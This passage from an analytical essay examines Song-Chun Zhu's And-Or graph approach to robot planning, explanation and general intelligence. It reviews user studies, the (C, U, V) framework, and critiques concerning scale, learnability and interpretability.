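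All participants watched the robot open a bottle once and fail once. One group saw only the videos. Three groups also saw the grammar display, the touch display or both, and the fifth read a short summary written by the researchers at the end of each video. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how much they trusted the robot's ability to open a medicine bottle. They then watched a new, successful attempt without any explanation and predicted each next action from eight options, so guessing would give an accuracy of 0.125.

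| Explanation | Mean trust | Prediction accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.7 | 0.481 |
| Grammar | 81.9 | 0.641 |
| Touch | 75.7 | 0.541 |
| Grammar and touch | 82.6 | 0.644 |
| Text summary | 70.1 | 0.593 |

Trust was significantly higher with the grammar display, alone or combined with touch, than with no explanation or with the text summary (p between 0.019 and 0.030). Predictions were significantly better with grammar and touch (p = 0.002), grammar alone (p = 0.004) and the text summary (p = 0.036) than with no explanation. The touch display alone made no significant difference to either measure, and no other pair of groups differed significantly.

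Edmonds and colleagues used the usual significance threshold of 0.05 for each comparison. Five groups make ten possible pairs, and a strict correction for ten comparisons would lower the threshold to 0.005, which only the two strongest prediction results would meet. The evidence that the grammar display helps people predict the robot's behaviour is therefore stronger than the evidence that it makes them trust the robot. Higher trust also may not reflect better judgement, since all participants had just seen the robot fail in one of two attempts.

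The touch model was important for opening the hardest bottle, but displaying it did little to increase the audience's trust. Edmonds and colleagues conclude that the components that most increase trust need not be the ones that contribute most to performance. They also note that other planners could produce similar displays, so the benefit comes from showing the steps as they happen and not specifically from And-Or graphs.

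### Planning with a person

In the bottle study, people watched a robot work alone. When a person and a robot share a task, each also needs to know what the other intends to do. In *Joint Mind Modeling for Explanation Generation in Complex Human-Robot Collaborative Tasks*, Gao, Gong and colleagues (2020) used a single STC-AOG to represent both the robot's plan for the team and its estimate of the plan the person has in mind. Each is a separate parse graph that covers the current sub-task, the next action and the relevant fluents, such as whether an apple has been sliced.

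The planner divides the sub-tasks between the two partners so that the team finishes as early as possible. The plan must also satisfy constraints from the causal graph, such as the rule that nobody can hold two objects at once.

To estimate the person's plan, the program simulates the movements that each possible plan would produce and compares them with what the person actually does. It then updates the probability of each plan:

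$$P_{new}(pg) = \frac{1}{Z}\, e^{-\mathit{diff}/T}\, \lambda^{n}\, P_{old}(pg)$$

Here *diff* is the difference between the simulated and observed movements, and *T* controls how much that difference matters. *n* is the number of times the robot has already explained this plan to the person, and λ is greater than 1, so each explanation increases the program's confidence that the person is following the plan. Gao and colleagues set *T* and λ by hand.

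In an example with invented numbers, the robot wants the person to fetch a plate, but the person is walking towards the lettuce. The two plans start equally likely, *T* is 1, and the robot has not explained anything yet. If *diff* is 1 for the plate and 0.2 for the lettuce, the probability of the plate plan falls from 0.50 to 0.31. A second observation with the same differences lowers it to 0.17.

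When the probability of the robot's preferred plan drops below a threshold, the robot gives an explanation that states both partners' current goals and actions and shows pictures of the objects before and after the action. If the person carries on with the lettuce anyway, the robot makes a new plan around that choice. The program always treats the robot's plan as correct, so an explanation can correct only the person.

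Gao and colleagues tested a robot's explanations in a video game in which a person and the robot make apple juice together. Ideally, the person finishes in 62 actions. The researchers assigned 29 students to three groups. In the first group, the robot explained itself whenever their plans diverged. In the second, it explained itself whenever the person had done nothing for 9.3 seconds. The third group received no explanations. The researchers excluded two people in the third group who got lost and never finished, leaving groups of 10, 10 and 7.

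Each team filled two orders. Completion times for the first order did not differ significantly across the three groups (p = 0.152), but Gao and colleagues report that teams were faster with plan-based explanations than with none (p = 0.044). That figure is doubtful, because the comparison they used could not give a value below 0.05 when the overall difference was so small. The comparison with the 9.3-second rule is the better test of whether estimating the person's plan is worthwhile, and that difference was not significant (p = 0.120). Completion times for the second order did not differ significantly across the groups either (p = 0.658).

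Participants' opinions differed more clearly. Those who received plan-based explanations rated the robot as more helpful and the teamwork as more efficient than the other two groups did, and the overall differences were significant (p = 0.019 and p = 0.029). With 27 people and one game, the study provides some evidence that people like well-timed explanations, but it does not establish that the explanations speed up the work.

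### Later grammars and current practice

Zhu's group has continued to use grammars for planning. In *Learning a Causal Transition Model for Object Cutting*, Zhang, Han and colleagues (2023) applied one to cutting objects into pieces. The robot learns the grammar from human demonstrations, and each rule that splits a piece into smaller pieces corresponds to a cut. To plan, the program looks for the best parse tree that ends in the desired pieces, using Monte Carlo tree search, which tries many possible sequences and concentrates on the promising ones. Zhang and colleagues tested the method in simulation and on a physical robot. It handled new set-ups better than the methods they compared it with, which they attribute to the way a grammar recombines its parts.

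Most current work on robot manipulation instead trains neural networks to produce a policy, which turns what the robot senses into its next movement without an explicit grammar of the task. *SSFold* (2024) does this for cloth. One part of its network chooses where to pick up the cloth and where to put it down, while another estimates the shape of the cloth hidden from the camera. The training combines simulation with recordings of human hands, and a single policy covers both smoothing and folding.

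Some of these systems still separate goals from movements. CMU Robotics Institute's *A new system helps robots adapt to articulated objects* describes ArticuBot, which opens doors and drawers. Its upper level selects what the robot's hand should do next, and its lower level learns how to move the hand to do it. This division resembles the upper and lower parts of a temporal graph, but both of ArticuBot's levels are learned policies. The team tried it on refrigerators, microwaves and cabinets in labs, lounges and kitchens on campus.

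Some recent work still uses explicit graphs. *SparTa* (2026) uses a few demonstrations to build a series of graphs of how objects relate to one another at each phase of a task. These graphs specify what the robot should achieve rather than how it should move, and the paper contrasts this approach with other recent work that learns tasks directly as actions. The cloth-folding system also kept the state of the objects separate from the actions that change it. Unlike that system, *SparTa* can use visual features from a pre-trained network to match objects across demonstrations.

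## The claim that the graph can support general intelligence

The video and robot systems used And-Or graphs for a few scenes and tasks at a time, but Zhu intends the graphs as a single way of representing whatever an intelligent system knows. He states this idea most fully in *AI*, the English version of a long essay he first published in Chinese in 2017.

### The crow and the parrot

Zhu complains in the essay that AI research split in the 1980s into fields that had little to do with one another, such as vision, language and robotics. To show what a reunited field should aim for, he compares two birds. A parrot can repeat a sentence it has often heard without knowing what the sentence refers to. He puts chatbots in this category, along with any system that learns one narrow task from a huge number of examples.

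The other bird is a wild crow in Japan with a nut it cannot crack. It drops the nut on a road, where cars crush the shell, but fetching the nut from the traffic is dangerous. The crow notices that cars stop at certain lights. It perches on a wire above a pedestrian crossing, drops the nut there, and walks over to eat once the cars have stopped. Zhu points out that nobody gave the crow labelled data, and that its brain runs on 0.1 to 0.2 watts. He concludes that a solution to general intelligence exists. He calls the approach he wants "small data for big tasks".

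How much the crow understands about traffic lights is Zhu's interpretation, and the story does not involve graphs. They come in when he describes what a machine with such abilities would have to represent. He builds four parts of a mind from the STC-AOG and its parse graphs:

| Part of the mind | Representation |
|---|---|
| General knowledge | the whole STC-AOG, with every possibility it allows |
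| The current situation | a parse graph of events up to now |
| Intentions and plans | a parse graph of the actions expected next |
| Attention | the part of a parse graph that matters for the current step |

A robot would have one such set for itself and an estimated set for each person it deals with. Zhu extends the idea to language and to social norms, which he describes as a grammar of how people are likely to behave. A new technology or policy can upset these norms, and the norms that replace them need a new graph. He calls the STC-AOG "a unifying expression" that can connect to both logic and neural networks. Values, and the functions that turn them into decisions, are components of the mind separate from the graph.

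### Common sense that pixels do not show

Zhu, Gao and colleagues (2020) developed the same argument into a research programme in *Dark, Beyond Deep*. The first author, Yixin Zhu, is a former student of Song-Chun Zhu, the last author. They argue that a scene's pixels contain only a small part of what people understand about it, and name five kinds of hidden knowledge: functionality, physics, intent, causality and utility.

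The main example is a photograph of a kitchen. A dog in the picture seems to float unless the viewer infers that it is on a glass table. A ketchup bottle is upside down because somebody wants gravity to bring the ketchup to the opening. A program that only labels objects would miss both facts, however many labelled photographs it was trained on.

The programme calls for "joint reasoning algorithms on a joint representation", which would combine the five kinds of hidden knowledge with ordinary recognition of objects and actions. An STC-AOG is an obvious candidate for this representation because it already joins objects, actions and causes, but another could also work. Physics and utility would need something more than a grammar, such as a simulator and a value function.

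### What the (C, U, V) framework keeps

The parse graph has a central place in Zhu's most recent theory. He, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Formulation of AGI in the (C, U, V) Framework*, describe an intelligent agent by its cognitive architecture (C), its skills (U) and its values (V). Di He is the first author and Zhu the last. In their example of a hungry agent in a kitchen, the architecture works through five steps:

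1. It selects the values that matter now, in this case food. The agent's own profile affects the choice, since a very diligent agent might put work before comfort.
2. It selects useful skills, such as recognising ingredients, reading a recipe and moving around.
3. It builds a parse graph of the scene, with nodes for things like the stove and the pot and links such as "the pot is on the stove".
4. It generates target parse graphs, which are future states that it expects to increase the selected values. One might contain a freshly cooked meal and another a reheated one.
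5. It acts to get from the current parse graph to a target.

A task is the path from the current parse graph to the target. If the current graph shows a whole carrot on the table and the target shows carrot slices in the pot, the task consists of the changes that turn the first graph into the second. The cloth-folding robot planned similarly.

But the And-Or grammar no longer generates the parse graphs. The paper's text does not mention And-Or graphs or any other grammar. It writes the third step as

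$$PG = PG_{Gen}(x, U_{select}; \theta_{PG})$$

where *x* is the scene, *U<sub>select</sub>* is the set of selected skills and *θ<sub>PG</sub>* is a set of adjustable parameters. The generator can be "any complex function class, such as a neural network". In the version that He and colleagues suggest, one network detects the objects and a second, designed to process graphs, works out how they are related. Training uses a dataset *D* of scenes that agents have already labelled with parse graphs. It adjusts the parameters to make the average difference between the labelled and generated graphs as small as possible:

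$$\min_{\theta_{PG}} \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{D} \mathrm{loss}\big(PG,\; PG_{Gen}(x, U_{select}; \theta_{PG})\big)$$

This makes the 2026 parse graph a general graph of things and relations. In 2006, a parse graph was a record of the choices made at the Or-nodes of a grammar, and the grammar gave each possible record a probability. In a temporal graph, cooking and reheating would be two readable branches of an Or-node, but here they are two possible outputs of a network. The network might learn that some combinations are impossible, but nobody could read such a rule from its parameters the way they could read it from a grammar.

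The training method also fits poorly with "small data for big tasks". He and colleagues propose training the networks on large labelled datasets, and expect this to let the networks handle new scenes without a combinatorial explosion in the number of graphs to consider.

The paper is theoretical and reports no experiments. Its mathematical results concern whether C, U and V settle down over time if they follow certain assumed equations, not whether an agent can learn to build the right graphs. It sets a standard for the generator called cognitive completeness, which requires that for every reasonable parse graph a person might form of a scene, some setting of the parameters produces it. A generator could meet that standard even if no training method found the right setting.

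In a conference speech on general intelligence in July 2026, published by the Chinese news portal 网易 as *朱松纯两万字演讲* (2026), Zhu described intelligence as exploration driven by an agent's own values, in contrast to passively fitting a model to data. In an interview with the journalist 晓静 (2026) at the same conference, *朱松纯：中国AI产业，不要被“马斯克信仰”带偏*, he accepted that large models had made progress in language and in using tools. But he said they still lack a stable representation of the world, causal mechanisms, goals of their own and judgements of value, so their abilities will not carry over reliably to open environments. This is an argument for some kind of structure, but not for And-Or graphs in particular.

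Independent assessments of the whole approach are scarce, and most of the evidence in its favour comes from Zhu's group and its collaborators. The journalist 晓静 reports that Zhu's institute has built a virtual agent, Tong Tong, which by the team's own measure matches a child of five or six in some abilities. 晓静 asks whether Zhu's route shows foresight or is a still unproven academic bet, and notes that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic continue to invest in large models.

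The case for the And-Or graph depends on three claims: that it can express many kinds of knowledge, that machines can learn it at a large enough scale, and that it makes a general system interpretable.

### Can one graph express many kinds of knowledge?

This claim has good support. Tu's general definition covers images, events and sentences, and Zhu's group used the same notation for shirts, bottle caps and making apple juice. *MusicAOG* (2025) applies it to written music, including the structure of a piece, its rhythm and its harmony. A shared notation also lets a system use one kind of knowledge to interpret another. For example, the presence of a food truck can help explain why people are waiting.

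However, being able to express something is a weak test of a notation. A programming language can express everything that an And-Or graph can, and nobody considers it a theory of intelligence. A notation is valuable if it makes important knowledge short to write down and easy to reason with. And-Or graphs do this best for things that have distinct parts, with a few distinct alternatives for each.

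In one experiment in the essay, Zhu's students studied why people found some chairs more comfortable than others. They used a physics simulation to calculate the pressure on six parts of a sitter's body and estimated a value function for each part. A node in a graph could store the results, but producing them takes the simulation.

Other people's minds are difficult for a different reason, which is the number of estimates required. Zhu notes that a group of *n* agents involves *n*(*n* − 1) estimates of another agent's mind, or 20 for a group of five. If each estimate includes what that agent thinks about the four other minds, there are 80 more, and every further level multiplies the number by four. An And-Or graph can represent all of these estimates, but an agent still has to compute them. The apple-juice robot estimated only what one partner was planning.

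A defender could reply that no notation makes this kind of reasoning easy, and that simulators and value functions can supply what the graph lacks. This reply is reasonable, and both the essay and the (C, U, V) framework already treat values as a separate component. But it implies that the graph is a useful common format for much of what an agent knows rather than a complete representation of a mind.

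### Can machines learn such graphs on a large enough scale?

Zhu expects a grammar to need few examples because it is built from reusable parts. If a task has five steps and there are four ways to do each, there are 1,024 complete sequences but only 20 alternatives to learn. A learner that has seen each alternative once could therefore do the task in hundreds of ways that nobody has shown it. It would need more examples if the choice at one step depended on the choice at another, and it must already be able to recognise the steps.

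The essay's best evidence is a 2015 experiment on tools, in which a system learned a task from one example and then had to do it with different objects. For shovelling soil, its first choice from a set of ordinary tools was a shovel and its second was a brush. When the researchers replaced the tools with household objects, it chose a pot first and a cup second. It also worked out where to hold each object, which part should touch the soil and how to move it.

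This shows how much a system can do with one example when it can already reason about shapes, materials and the effects of actions, but not where that ability comes from. Zhu himself grants that millions of years of evolution shaped human intelligence, and asks, "Isn't this just big data?" He answers that AI research usually considers only what an individual learns in a lifetime, and he admits that nobody knows how many tasks it takes to shape a mind.

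The same applies to the crow, which needed little data because it had inherited a crow's brain. A machine needs a substitute for that inheritance. In Zhu's systems, people largely supplied it by building the video graphs for two scenes by hand and designing the bottle-opening robot's basic actions. The (C, U, V) paper proposes getting it from large labelled datasets.

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argued against building human knowledge into AI systems in his essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), which is not aimed at Zhu. In chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision, he wrote, researchers built their own understanding of the problem into their programs, which helped at first. General methods based on search and learning later overtook those programs because these methods could use ever more computation. He concluded that researchers should build in ways of discovering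 structure rather than the structure people have already discovered.

This objection is serious for graphs that people write by hand, but less so for a grammar that a machine learns. It also relies on a pattern in the history of AI that may not always hold, and may hold less well for robots, whose experience is much slower and more expensive to collect than text. However, attempts to learn And-Or graphs have used only small sets of examples, and no And-Or graph covers anything close to the range of a large neural model.

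In the essay, Zhu wrote that a "parrot" model could perform only the task it was trained for. This is no longer true, since a large language model can hold a conversation, write text and help with programming, as Zhu acknowledged in his interview with 晓静.

Large language models learn from vastly more data than any crow, so Zhu can argue that there must be a way to learn from less. In the July interview, he also objected to treating high scores on particular problems as general intelligence. But these models can handle a wide range of tasks without anyone giving them an And-Or graph, and learning such graphs on the scale of general intelligence has not yet been achieved.

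### Would an explicit graph make a general system interpretable?

Zhu criticizes deep networks because people can interpret only the final layer, which gives the answer, while the layers before it are "a mystery". The nodes of a parse graph, by contrast, stand for named objects, actions and causes. The bottle-opening study offers some support for this argument, since seeing the robot's grammar helped people predict its next action, but that grammar covered only a handful of actions.

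In the (C, U, V) framework, the graph comes from neural networks that nobody can interpret. If a robot tips soup onto the floor because its parse graph described the pot as empty, anyone can find that error in the graph, but the graph doesn't show why the detector missed the soup or whether it will do so again. The graph can also look more reliable than it is. If a network gets each of ten labels right 95% of the time, and its errors are independent, it gets all ten right only about 60% of the time.

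The reasons for the robot's goals are also hidden, because learned functions select the skills and generate the target graphs. A person could read which meal the robot intends to cook but not why it chose that one. In the last step, a policy turns "states" into actions, and the paper does not require those states to be parse graphs. If the policy can also use the camera directly, it can act on information that is missing from the graph. The graph might then give a plausible account of the robot's behaviour without causing it.

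Even a partial explanation has practical value. People cannot explain how they recognise a pot either, but they still give useful reasons for what they do with it. An explicit graph also helps an engineer locate faults. If the graph is wrong, the problem is in perception, and if the graph is right but the action is wrong, the problem is in a later stage. To test whether the graph influences the robot's actions, the engineer can change "the pot is empty" to "the pot is full" and see whether the robot behaves differently.

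This defence is strongest for a system that can act only through its graph. The bottle-opening robot came close to this, because its grammar could rule out actions. He and colleagues call for transparency and explainability in research on general intelligence, but their framework does not require a system to act only through its graph. A graph of everything a general system knows would be far too large for anyone to read. People would need software to pick out the relevant part, and they would have to trust that software too.
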